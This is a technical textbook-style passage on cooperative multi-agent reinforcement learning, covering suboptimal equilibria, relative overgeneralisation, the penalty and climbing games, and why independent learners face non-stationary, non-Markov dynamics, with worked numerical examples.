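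### Equilibria below the team optimum

Every team optimum is a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can raise the shared return above its maximum by changing its own policy. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, note that this need not hold when agents have different rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting alone.

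The converse is false even in very small games. In another example from the paper by Zhang and colleagues on networked teams, two agents repeatedly choose between $a$ and $b$ in a single state that both see.

| | Agent 2 plays $a$ | Agent 2 plays $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays $a$ | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays $b$ | 0 | 1 |

Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 play $a$. The average reward per step is

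$$J(p,q) = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p - q + 3pq,$$

and its partial derivatives are $3q-1$ for agent 1 and $3p-1$ for agent 2. If both probabilities are below $1/3$, both derivatives are negative, so gradient ascent lowers $p$ and $q$ until both agents always play $b$. The team then earns 1 per step instead of 2. From there, either agent would earn 0 by switching to $a$ alone.

The same return can be written as

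$$J(p,q) = \tfrac{2}{3} + 3\left(p-\tfrac13\right)\left(q-\tfrac13\right),$$

which shows a third equilibrium at $p = q = 1/3$. If one agent stays at $1/3$, the return is $2/3$ whatever the other does. But this equilibrium is unstable, since the return rises if both agents move in the same direction.

With very small steps in the probabilities themselves, the team ends at the lower value, 1, if $p+q$ starts below $2/3$, and at 2 if it starts above. This is because the two derivatives add up to $3(p+q-\tfrac23)$, so $p+q$ moves away from $2/3$. A uniformly random starting point leads to the lower value with probability $2/9$.

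Agents that take turns can reach a different outcome than gradient ascent does from the same start. Suppose $p = 0$ and $q = 0.4$. Gradient ascent ends with a team reward of 1, because 0.4 is below $2/3$. If agent 1 moves first with a full best response, it picks $a$, since $q$ is above $1/3$. Agent 2 then also picks $a$, and the team reward is 2. If agent 2 moves first, it picks $b$, and the team reward is 1.

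A central learner avoids this problem because it chooses a probability $x$ for each joint action. Its return is $2x_{aa} + x_{bb}$, which is linear and has no local optimum below 2. Starting from $(b,b)$, it can move 0.1 of the probability to $(a,a)$ and raise the return from 1 to 1.1. If two independent agents each play $a$ with probability 0.1, they both play $a$ only 1% of the time and mismatch 18% of the time, so the return falls to 0.83. Along the line $p = q$, the return does not get back to 1 until both probabilities reach $2/3$.

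Zhang and colleagues cite a result that, for central learners maximising average reward, every stationary point of the policy gradient is a global optimum if the states form an irreducible and aperiodic chain under every policy. The 2-by-2 game has only one state, which always follows itself, so it meets these conditions, and both agents see everything. The inferior optimum appears only because the agents must use a product policy.

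The *Nash gap*, a common test for convergence, cannot detect the loss. An agent's Nash gap is the most it could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. At $(b,b)$ both agents have a gap of zero, although the team earns half of what it could.

Matsunaga and colleagues point out that an equilibrium can be arbitrarily far below the optimum. If we raise the reward for $(a,a)$ from 2 to 1,000, $(b,b)$ is still an equilibrium and still earns 1. But it becomes much easier to avoid, because $a$ is now the better action if the partner plays it more than once in 1,001 steps. Penalizing mismatches makes $(b,b)$ harder to avoid. If $(a,a)$ earns 2 again but each mismatch earns $-1{,}000$, agent 1 should play $a$ only if its partner plays it almost half the time or more.

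Matsunaga and colleagues show that the outcome can depend heavily on the starting point in a game with three actions. The agents earn 5 if both choose $A$, 10 if both choose $B$, 20 if both choose $C$, and −20 if their choices differ. When both agents started by playing $A$ with probability 0.6, independent updates and updates in turn both ended at $(A,A)$, the worst of the three equilibria. If the partner splits the remaining probability equally between $B$ and $C$, the average rewards are −5 for $A$, −14 for $B$ and −12 for $C$, so $A$ is the best response. Against a partner that plays all three actions equally often, $C$ has the highest average reward, and the agents would move towards the optimum, $(C,C)$.

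### Relative overgeneralisation

In some games, starting with equal probabilities leads the agents the wrong way. Li and colleagues test learners on this one:

| What the two agents play | Shared reward |
|---|---|
| both play $a_1$ | 8 |
| both play $a_2$, or both play $a_3$ | 6 |
| one plays $a_2$ and the other plays $a_3$ | 0 |
| only one of them plays $a_1$ | −12 |

The team optimum is $(a_1,a_1)$, with a reward of 8. Against a partner that chooses uniformly among the three actions, $a_1$ averages $(8-12-12)/3 \approx -5.33$, while $a_2$ and $a_3$ both average $-2$. Each agent therefore moves away from $a_1$, which lowers the average reward of $a_1$ further for the other. In Li and colleagues' experiments, independent Q-learners ended up at the joint actions with a reward of 6.

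This is *relative overgeneralisation*, in which an agent prefers an action that does well on average against the others' current behaviour to the action that is part of the team optimum. It can happen even when the agent's estimates are perfectly accurate. While the partner plays at random, an expected reward of −2 is better than −5.33, and no other policy would give the team a higher expected reward.

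To find out when $a_1$ becomes the best response, suppose the partner plays it with probability $x$ and splits the rest evenly. The average rewards are then

$$a_1:\; 8x - 12(1-x) = 20x - 12, \qquad a_2 \text{ and } a_3:\; -12x + 3(1-x) = 3 - 15x.$$

Action $a_1$ is better if $35x > 15$, so the partner must play $a_1$ with probability above $3/7 \approx 0.43$. If the partner puts all the remaining probability on $a_2$, the threshold rises to $9/19 \approx 0.47$, because $a_2$ is then a better alternative.

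Larger teams make this harder. Suppose the payoffs depend in the same way on whether all six of an agent's teammates play $a_1$. The probability that all six play it must then be above $3/7$, so if they act independently, each must play $a_1$ more than about 87% of the time.

Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, trace the term to work by Wiegand in 2004 on cooperative coevolution, in which separate populations evolve the parts of a joint solution. Evaluating one part against random partners has the same effect there as averaging over an agent's teammates. Their own example shows that the problem does not require penalties:

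| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| $c$ | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Against a uniform partner, $a$ averages 3.33, $b$ averages 3.67 and $c$ averages 4.33, so the agents tend towards $(c,c)$, which is worth 7. In a third game, from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, two agents earn 3 if both play $A$, −6 if only one does and 0 if neither does. All three games have similar thresholds, and a uniform partner falls below each of them:

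| Game | Average of the optimal action against a uniform partner | Best average of another action | Probability the partner must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | −5.33 | −2 | 0.43 |
| Wei and Luke | 3.33 | 4.33 | 0.39 |
| Zhu and colleagues | −3 | −2 | 0.40 |

Wei and Luke note that relative overgeneralisation needs at least three actions per agent. Two are not enough if each agent's partner chooses its actions uniformly at random. Suppose $(a,a)$ earns $M$, $(b,b)$ earns a smaller amount $N$, $(a,b)$ earns $u$, and $(b,a)$ earns $v$. Agent 1 prefers $b$ on average if $v + N > M + u$, and agent 2 prefers it if $u + N > M + v$. Adding the two inequalities gives $N > M$, a contradiction, so at least one agent does not prefer $b$. The 2-by-2 game of Zhang and colleagues can still trap both agents because its partners need not be uniform, and the agents can get trapped when both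 already favour $b$.

Relative overgeneralisation also appears in tasks with many states. Li and colleagues trained two predators that earned 1 for catching a prey together and lost $P$ if only one of them attacked. Independent Q-learning succeeded with $P = 0$ but failed with penalties of 0.3, 0.5 and 1. If we simplify the hunt to a single decision in which waiting earns nothing, attacking has a positive expected reward only if the partner also attacks with probability above $P/(1+P)$. This threshold is 0.23 for $P = 0.3$ and 0.5 for $P = 1$, and two predators that explore at random may rarely attack together. The effect is not equally severe in every task. Independent Q-learning was competitive on most of the StarCraft maps that Li and colleagues also tested.

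### The penalty and climbing games

Claus and Boutilier (1998) asked in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* whether seeing its partner's actions helps an agent. They compared independent learners, which keep a value for each of their own actions, with *joint-action learners*, which keep a value for each joint action and count how often the partner has played each of its actions. Both kinds favored actions with higher estimated values and explored less over time.

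In a game that gave a reward of 10 for matching choices and 0 otherwise, independent learners and joint-action learners both soon coordinated, and the joint-action learners were only slightly faster. A joint-action learner chooses its action by averaging the values it has learned for joint actions, weighted by how often its partner has taken each action. An independent learner estimates the same average directly from its rewards, so knowing the partner's actions has little effect on the joint-action learner's choices.

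Their *penalty game* has two optimal joint actions, a safe alternative and a penalty $k \le 0$ for aiming at different optima:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| $b$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $c$ | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

If the partner chooses uniformly at random, $a$ and $c$ average $(10+k)/3$ and $b$ averages $2/3$, so $b$ has the highest average when $k$ is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that with $k = -100$ the agents were almost certain to settle on $(b,b)$, which gives a reward of 2. They reached an optimum more often as $k$ approached 0.

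Matignon and colleagues got a very different result at $k = -100$: independent Q-learners reached an optimum in 97% of 500 trials. They had tuned the exploration schedule for each game, and they report that changing a single setting could turn success into failure. The penalty game is therefore avoidable with the right schedule, but an engineer may have to find that schedule by trial and error. Tuning helped much less in the *climbing game*, where only 16% of trials succeeded:

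| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| $b$ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Agent 1 chooses the row. Against a uniform partner, its actions $a$, $b$ and $c$ average −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67, while agent 2's average −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so both start by favouring $c$. In the run that Claus and Boutilier show, the agents first settled on $(c,c)$, worth 5. One agent then found that switching to $b$ earned 6, after which the other also switched to $b$, and they stayed at $(b,b)$, worth 7. Each switch raised the shared reward, as the proof of improvement in turns requires, but reaching 11 would need both agents to switch to $a$ at once, because the reward is −30 if only one does.

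Matignon and colleagues call an equilibrium *shadowed* if one agent deviating from it can produce a lower reward than any single agent's deviation from some other joint policy. If one agent deviates from $(a,a)$ or $(b,b)$, the reward can be −30, whereas a single agent's deviation from $(c,c)$ never gives less than 0. This makes $c$ attractive to agents whose partners are still exploring, even though $(c,c)$ is not an equilibrium.

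Claus and Boutilier also state a convergence theorem for repeated games with a shared reward. It requires that step sizes shrink in the usual way, that agents keep trying every action, and that their probability of choosing an action other than the one they currently rate highest goes to zero. Under these conditions, the probability that the agents play a deterministic Nash equilibrium approaches 1 for both kinds of learner. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium they reach. Claus and Boutilier argue informally that as exploration becomes rare, the agents almost never explore at the same time, so each can test changes to its own action while its partner's behavior stays steady. For the same reason, they are very unlikely to try the joint switch from $(b,b)$ to $(a,a)$ often enough to learn its value.

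Convergence can also be slow. Suppose agent 2 is a joint-action learner that knows all nine rewards and has seen agent 1 play $c$ 200 times. If agent 1 now switches to $b$ for good, agent 2 should also play $b$, which earns 7, rather than $c$, which earns 6. But agent 2's counts include the 200 old plays of $c$, against which $b$ earns 0 and $c$ earns 5, so it switches to $b$ only after agent 1 has played $b$ more than 1,000 times. Claus and Boutilier report that using only recent plays helped in their early experiments.

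*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the comparison with policy gradients, using agents that learn individual action values and agents that train using the values of joint actions. Both methods have the same expected gradient, because each agent's update averages the joint values over its partner's actions. In the climbing game, both converged to $(c,c)$ and did not reach even the equilibrium worth 7, probably because agents that almost always play $c$ get very little data on $b$ and change its probability very slowly.

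The two games are still standard tests. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses both, with penalties from 0 to −100. *QSIM* (2026) uses the climbing game to check whether a new algorithm can escape a local optimum.

### Person-by-person optimality

Economists and control theorists studied the same gap decades before multi-agent reinforcement learning. In team theory, which grew out of the economist Jacob Marschak's work, a joint policy is *person-by-person optimal* if no member can improve the team's result by changing only their own policy. With a shared reward, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium. Bertsekas (2021), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning*, calls such a policy *agent-by-agent optimal* and proves that a form of policy iteration converges to one.

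Roy Radner showed in 1962 that in certain static teams, where no member's action affects what another member observes, a person-by-person optimal solution is also the team optimum. This holds, and the solution is unique, if the cost is continuously differentiable and strictly convex in all the members' actions together. For a team that maximises a reward, strict concavity replaces strict convexity.

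Suppose two agents choose numbers $u$ and $v$ and receive the smooth, strictly concave reward $3u + 3v - u^2 - v^2 - uv$. Agent 1's best response is $u = (3-v)/2$ and agent 2's is $v = (3-u)/2$. If $v$ starts at 0 and the agents take turns, they choose $u = 1.5$, $v = 0.75$, $u = 1.125$, $v \approx 0.94$, approaching the optimum at $u = v = 1$. When neither agent can increase the reward by changing only its own number, both partial derivatives are zero, and a concave function has its maximum wherever its partial derivatives are all zero.

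The conclusion can fail if the reward is not differentiable. Suppose two robots raise the ends of a beam to heights $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is the height of the lower end minus a penalty for effort, $\min(u,v) - 0.1u^2 - 0.1v^2$. This reward is strictly concave, but it has a kink wherever $u = v$. If both ends are on the floor, a robot that lifts alone incurs the penalty without raising the lower end, so neither robot moves. If both lifted their ends to height 1, the reward would be 0.8.

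It is also not enough for the reward to be concave in each agent's choice separately. In the 2-by-2 game, the return $1 - p - q + 3pq$ is linear in each of $p$ and $q$ when the other is fixed, so it is concave in each. The term $3pq$ prevents it from being concave in both together, which allows a second local optimum. Product policies over finite sets of actions usually produce such terms. In a one-state game, these terms disappear if the reward is a sum of separate terms, $r_1(a_1) + r_2(a_2)$. Each agent's best action is then the same whatever its partner does, and every Nash equilibrium is a team optimum.

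## What changes when the other agents learn

So far, the other agents have either kept their policies or waited while one agent improved its own. When they all learn at once, agent $i$'s per-agent MDP changes while agent $i$ is still trying to solve it. The joint model stays the same, and only the weights in the average move. With $\pi_{-i}^t$ for the others' policies at step $t$, the averages become

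$$\bar P_i^t(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}^t(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i}), \qquad \bar r_i^t(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}^t(a_{-i} \mid s)\, r(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

### How fast the average can drift

We measure a change in probabilities by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. For a given state and action of agent $i$,

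$$\sum_{s'} \big|\bar P_i^{t+1}(s' \mid s,a_i) - \bar P_i^t(s' \mid s,a_i)\big| \le \sum_{a_{-i}} \big|\pi_{-i}^{t+1}(a_{-i} \mid s) - \pi_{-i}^t(a_{-i} \mid s)\big| \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The last sum is 1, so the transition probabilities move by at most the L1 change in the others' joint policy.

To split this change among the agents, suppose there are two others, whose policies change from $p$ and $q$ to $p'$ and $q'$. For any pair of actions $b$ and $c$,

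$$p'(b)\,q'(c) - p(b)\,q(c) = \big[p'(b) - p(b)\big]\,q'(c) + p(b)\,\big[q'(c) - q(c)\big].$$

Summing absolute values over $b$ and $c$ gives at most $\|p'-p\|_1 + \|q'-q\|_1$. With more agents, we switch their policies one at a time and get

$$\big\|\bar P_i^{t+1}(\cdot \mid s,a_i) - \bar P_i^t(\cdot \mid s,a_i)\big\|_1 \le \sum_{j \ne i} \big\|\pi_j^{t+1}(\cdot \mid s) - \pi_j^t(\cdot \mid s)\big\|_1.$$

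Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, proves the same bound for partners that update between episodes. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, use the same one-at-a-time decomposition. They also separate the part of the shift caused by the other agents' updates from the part caused by the agent's own. Only the other agents' updates change the per-agent MDP.

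The number of joint actions does not appear in the bound. If six teammates each raise their probability of one of two actions from 0.50 to 0.52, each policy moves by 0.04 and the bound is 0.24, although there are 64 combinations of their actions. The actual change in their joint policy is about 0.08, so the bound can be loose. *Partial Action Replacement* (2025) has a similar result for the distribution of states that a team visits, which shifts by an amount that grows at most additively with the number of agents that change policy.

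### How far the return can move

As Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, an agent's return can change even if its own policy does not. To bound this change, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, keep $\pi_i$ fixed, and let $D$ be the largest L1 change in the others' joint policy in any state. Write $V$ and $V'$ for the values before and after the change, and $Q$ for the old joint action values. The Bellman equations give

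$$V'(s) - V(s) = \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \sum_{a_{-i}} \big[\pi'_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s) - \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\big]\, Q(s,a_i,a_{-i}) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{s'} P'(s' \mid s)\,\big[V'(s') - V(s')\big],$$

where $P'(s' \mid s)$ is the transition probability under the new joint policy.

The differences in square brackets in the first term add up to zero, so the update moves at most $D/2$ of the probability from some action lists to others. Since $Q$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, the first term is at most $D/(2(1-\gamma))$ in size. If $M$ is the largest value of $|V'-V|$ in any state, then $M \le D/(2(1-\gamma)) + \gamma M$, and therefore

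$$M \le \frac{D}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because a single bad action can lose the whole future return, and the other because the partner can take that action at any later step. Suppose two robots earn 1 for each step that they hold up a beam, and nothing from the step when robot 2 lets go. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 10 if robot 2 never lets go. If it instead lets go with probability 0.01 per step, then $D = 0.02$ and the bound on the loss is 1. The new return satisfies $V' = 0.99\,(1 + 0.9\,V')$, so $V' \approx 9.08$ and the loss is 0.92. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) has the same squared factor in its bound on how updates by some agents affect the returns of the rest.

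The bound holds for every policy of agent $i$, so the value of its best response also changes by at most $D/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$. The best response itself can change abruptly. If robot 2's probability of gripping low falls from 0.51 to 0.49, robot 1's best response changes from always gripping low to always gripping high, although robot 1 loses very little reward by delaying the switch.

### Weak coupling

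These bounds assume that the others' actions can completely change agent $i$'s reward and next-state distribution, but often their effect is smaller. Let $c_r$ be the largest change in agent $i$'s reward that the others can cause by switching actions in a given state while agent $i$ keeps its own action. Let $c_P$ be the largest such change in the next-state distribution, measured in total variation distance. In the crate problem, $c_P = 0.8$, because robot 2 can change the chance of a lift from 0.9 to 0.1.

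The bound on the transitions is now $c_P$ times the L1 change in the others' joint policy, because moving probability from one action list to another changes the next-state distribution by at most $c_P$ times as much as it changes the policy. When robot 2's probability of gripping low falls from 0.8 to 0.7, its policy changes by 0.2 in L1. The chance that robot 1's low grip succeeds falls from 0.74 to 0.66, an L1 change of 0.16, which equals the bound of $0.8 \times 0.2$.

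For the return, the same switch changes $Q$ by at most $c_r + \gamma c_P/(1-\gamma)$, which gives

$$M \le \frac{D}{2(1-\gamma)}\left(c_r + \frac{\gamma\, c_P}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

When $c_r = c_P = 1$, this is the earlier bound. Suppose two robots work in neighbouring aisles and only occasionally block each other, so that $c_r = 0$ and $c_P = 0.05$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $D = 0.02$, the bound falls from 1 to 0.045.

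Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs*, use a related measure, $\delta$, for agents that each have their own part of the state. $\delta$ is the largest effect that the other agents' states and actions can have on an agent's next state. When it is small, each agent can plan in a small local MDP and ignore most of what the others do. In simulated patrolling and target tracking, agents that took turns planning this way reached 99% and 95% of the optimum on average, in 10–20% of the time an exact algorithm needed. The paper's guarantee also requires rewards with diminishing returns.

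Coupling can differ from one partner to another, so each partner's policy change should have its own weight in the sum. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three agents, one of which has no effect on the other two, so even a large change in its policy causes no drift for them. The paper measures policy change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another distance-like measure between distributions. The L1 distance is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so a divergence of 0.0002 keeps $D$ below 0.02.

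### Small changes and slow changes

Q-learning still works approximately if the other agents' policies stay close to one fixed joint policy. In *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, Csáji and Monostori (2008) analyse environments whose transitions and costs vary within limits, and prove a relaxed convergence theorem that they apply to Q-learning. *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs* likewise shows that the learner eventually learns near-optimal values.

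Slow change can add up. A partner that shifts 0.01 of its probability per update can go from always playing low to always playing high in 100 updates. Malenfant studies how long something an agent has learned, such as a sequence of steps that appears in most of its successful runs, stays useful under such drift. The number of episodes for which it is guaranteed to stay useful is inversely proportional to the partner's learning rate. In a two-player corridor game, the measured lifetimes followed this relation almost perfectly ($R^2 > 0.9999$).

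### Non-stationary is not the same as non-Markov

If the other agents change their policies on a schedule that no agent's actions affect, agent $i$'s process is non-stationary but still Markov. A planner that knew the schedule could compute a best response with a separate table for each time step.

Learning partners don't follow a schedule. Their policies depend on their experience, and agent $i$ helped to produce that experience. Let $h$ be the history of states and agent $i$'s actions up to now, and let $\Pr(a_{-i} \mid h)$ be the probability that the others take $a_{-i}$ after that history. Then

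$$\Pr(s' \mid h,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Pr(a_{-i} \mid h)\, P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where $s$ is the last state in $h$. If the weights differ between histories that end in the same state, the current state may not be enough to predict the next one.

*The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* makes this precise with two new concepts, *divergent learning paths* and the *observability* of the effects of others' actions. In the notation used here, the process is not Markov for agent $i$ under three conditions:

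- **Another agent learns.** At least one other agent changes its policy in response to experience.
- **Learning paths diverge.** Two possible histories of the same length end in the same state $s$, but leave the others with different action probabilities there.
- **The effect is observable.** In $s$, agent $i$ has an action for which these two sets of probabilities lead to different next-state distributions.

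To prove this, let $h$ and $h'$ be the two histories, and let $a_i$ be the action in the last condition. The formula above gives $\Pr(\cdot \mid h,a_i)$ and $\Pr(\cdot \mid h',a_i)$, which differ by the last condition. If the process were Markov, they would be equal, since the state, action and step are the same, so the process is not Markov. Adding a clock to the state would help if the other agents' policies changed on a fixed schedule, but it does not help here because the histories have the same length.

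Each condition matters. If the other agents do not learn and react only to the current state, the original derivation applies. If their learning has converged, different histories no longer lead to different policies. If they have no influence on agent $i$'s transitions or rewards, agent $i$'s problem does not depend on what they have learned.

### A learning run in the two-state game

In the two-state game, two exploratory moves are enough to meet all three conditions. Suppose two independent Q-learners have learned to play (1,1) in both states. In state 0, the partner values action 1 at 4.74 and action 0 at 4.26. Agent 1 now explores by playing 0 twice in a row. Each time, the partner plays 1, receives nothing and stays in state 0, so its target is 0.9 times its own best value there. With a step size of 0.6, its value for action 1 becomes

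$$0.4 \times 4.74 + 0.6 \times 0.9 \times 4.74 \approx 4.46, \qquad 0.4 \times 4.46 + 0.6 \times 0.9 \times 4.46 \approx 4.19.$$

The partner now rates action 0 higher and switches to it. Before agent 1 explored, its action 1 led from state 0 to state 1 with probability 1. Now the probability is 0.

In a second history, agent 1 plays action 1 twice. The game moves from state 0 to state 1 and back, and the partner's values do not change. Both histories end in state 0 after two steps, but agent 1's action 1 succeeds after one and fails after the other. The three conditions therefore hold. Agent 1's own table does not indicate the coming failure, because its two exploratory moves left its values at 4.74 and 4.26.

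If we continue the calculation, the partner soon changes its mind again:

| After | Partner's value for 1 | Partner's value for 0 | Partner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 4.74 | 4.26 | 1 |
| agent 1 explores once | 4.46 | 4.26 | 1 |
| agent 1 explores twice | 4.19 | 4.26 | 0 |
| the partner plays 0 once | 4.19 | 4.00 | 1 |

A single poor reward for action 0 is enough to make the partner switch back to action 1, so agent 1 can see the same action in the same state work, fail and work again within a few steps.

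With a smaller step size, it takes more exploratory moves by agent 1 to make the partner switch. At 0.1, each one lowers the partner's value for action 1 by only 1%, so the partner switches after eleven in a row. But if agent 1 keeps exploring at a constant rate, such a run will eventually occur.

### Which of Q-learning's conditions fail

The only condition of Watkins and Dayan's theorem that fails is fixed dynamics. Agent 1 can still try every action endlessly and shrink its step sizes properly, but both make it harder to cope with a changing partner. Agent 1's exploration changed its partner's policy in the example, and shrinking step sizes give old data too much weight. Suppose robot 1 has pulled low 1,000 times for an average reward of 7.4, and robot 2 then changes its grip so that the average drops to 2.6. With a step size of $1/k$, robot 1's estimate of the immediate reward is the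 average over all its low pulls, so it takes another 1,000 low pulls to fall to 5. With a constant step size of 0.1, it takes only seven, but the estimate never stops fluctuating.

Claus and Boutilier's theorem guarantees convergence for some independent learners in repeated games with a shared reward. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) therefore goes too far, for games with a shared reward, in saying that learning partners rule out any convergence guarantee. The single-agent proof fails when the partners learn, and a proof for the team has to analyse all the learners together.

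An agent's table can also converge without the Markov property. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves this for soft Q-learning, a variant of Q-learning that replaces the maximum with a smooth average. The agent collects its data with a fixed policy, and the effect of the missing history is averaged over the long-run distribution that this policy produces. The table converges to the solution of the resulting averaged model. Whether that solution is close to the best policy in the real environment depends on further structure, such as a memory that tracks the hidden state well enough.

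### Old experience describes old partners

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network and trains it on a *replay memory*, a store of past transitions that the agent samples repeatedly. This makes training more stable and lets the agent learn more from each transition. But agent $i$ usually stores only $s$, $a_i$, the reward and $s'$. The stored transitions therefore come from a mixture of per-agent MDPs, one for each past joint policy of the others.

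Suppose robot 2 used to grip low with probability 0.8 and now does so with probability 0.2. If three quarters of the memory is from before the change, robot 1's low grip appears to succeed with probability $0.75 \times 0.74 + 0.25 \times 0.26 = 0.62$, and its high grip with probability 0.38. Robot 1 therefore learns to grip low, although the high grip now succeeds 74% of the time. Its policy is a good response to a partner that picks the old or new policy at random at every step, which robot 2 never did.

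Keeping the replay memory can work better than discarding it. Foerster and colleagues trained teams of three and five StarCraft marines, each controlled by its own network, to fight equally large enemy groups. In every case, agents with an ordinary replay memory did better than agents with none, despite the obsolete data. Without replay, the networks overfitted to their current behaviour once exploration became rare. Old data also harmed recurrent networks less, because a whole episode contains evidence of roughly when it took place. If an agent's allies made many random moves, for example, the episode probably came from early in training.

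*Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance, because keeping old data biases the estimate towards the old dynamics, while discarding them makes it noisier. Suppose robot 1 has 80 low pulls from before a change in robot 2's policy and 20 from after it. If robot 2's probability of gripping low fell only from 0.8 to 0.75, the true success rate fell from 0.74 to 0.70. Using all 100 pulls gives a typical error of about 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the 20 new ones, so robot 1 should keep the old data. If robot 2's probability fell to 0.2 instead, the estimate from all 100 pulls is off by about 0.39, and robot 1 should discard the old data.

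### Two ways to restore a fixed model

Agent $i$'s dynamics change only because the others' policies change, so one remedy is to treat their joint policy as a *context* $c$. The averages $\bar P_i^c$ and $\bar r_i^c$ are fixed within each context, so if agent $i$ could see $c$, it could learn action values $Q_i(s,c,a_i)$ without mixing data collected under different joint policies. Foerster and colleagues trace the idea to Gerald Tesauro's hyper Q-learning (2003), which adds an estimate of the others' policies to the state. When the policies are neural networks, the full context could be millions of weights, so practical methods use short labels ("fingerprints") or learned summaries.

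Agent $i$ usually cannot see the context and has to infer it from experience. Lin and colleagues note that this is harder than inferring a fixed hidden state, because the other agents' policies change while agent $i$ collects evidence about them. The other agents may also be modelling agent $i$ in the same way, so each has to guess what the others are guessing.

A context that contains only the current policy also leaves out how the policy will change. In the two-state run, the partner plays 1 whether it values that action at 4.74 or 4.46. The context is the same in both cases, but at 4.46 one more exploratory move makes the partner switch. To predict the switch, the state must include the partner's table and the dynamics must include its learning rule.

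Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, build this into the model. In an *active Markov game*, each agent $j$ has policy parameters $\theta_j$ and an update rule $U_j(\theta'_j \mid \theta_j, \tau_j)$, where $\tau_j$ is its latest transition: the state, the joint action, its reward and the next state. If agent $i$ keeps its own policy fixed, the joint dynamics of the state and the others' parameters are

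$$\Pr(s',\theta'_{-i} \mid s,\theta_{-i},a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s;\theta_{-i})\, P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\, U_{-i}(\theta'_{-i} \mid \theta_{-i},\tau_{-i}).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on time or earlier history, so the larger process is stationary and Markov. If an update rule also uses a replay memory or a shrinking step size, $\theta$ must include these too. As Malenfant stresses, the agent may not be able to observe this larger state.

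If the model includes the partner's learning rule, agent $i$ can plan to influence what its partner learns. Take the 2-by-2 game in which $(a,a)$ earns 2, $(b,b)$ earns 1 and mismatches earn 0, and suppose both agents are playing $b$. The partner plays a best response to agent 1's last three moves, staying with $b$ in a tie, so it switches to $a$ once agent 1 has played $a$ at least twice in the last three steps. In the per-agent MDP with the partner fixed at $b$, switching to $a$ only lowers agent 1's return. In the model with the learning rule, agent 1 can switch to $a$ and earn 0 twice, then 2 at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted return is $0.81 \times 20 = 16.2$, compared with 10 for staying at $b$.

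With $\gamma = 0.7$, the same plan would be worth slightly less than staying. For this reason, Kim and colleagues maximise the long-run average reward instead of the discounted return. They allow the other agents' policies to settle at a fixed point or into a repeating cycle, and in the second case they average the reward over the cycle. If no agent can raise its average reward by changing its initial policy or its update rule, the agents are in an *active equilibrium*. Nash equilibria are the special case in which the policies are fixed and the agents randomise independently.

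The algorithm, FURTHER, uses observations of the other agents' actions and doesn't need access to their parameters or update rules. It trains one network to infer a short summary of their current policies and how these change, and passes the summary to a second network that chooses actions. In the paper's benchmarks, FURTHER reached better long-run behaviour than methods that ignored the others' learning or looked only a few updates ahead. However, the agent must observe its teammates' actions, which an independent learner does not do.

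### How stable independent learners are in practice

Independent learning remains common because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it is simple, scales to many agents and reuses single-agent code. It often works. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that independent Q-learners with a shared reward converged even though they violate the assumptions of the proof. The paper treats its task as a series of one-step choices, in which actions do not affect later states. In our terms $c_P = 0$, which makes this case easier than the two-state game because partners can change an agent's rewards but not its transitions.

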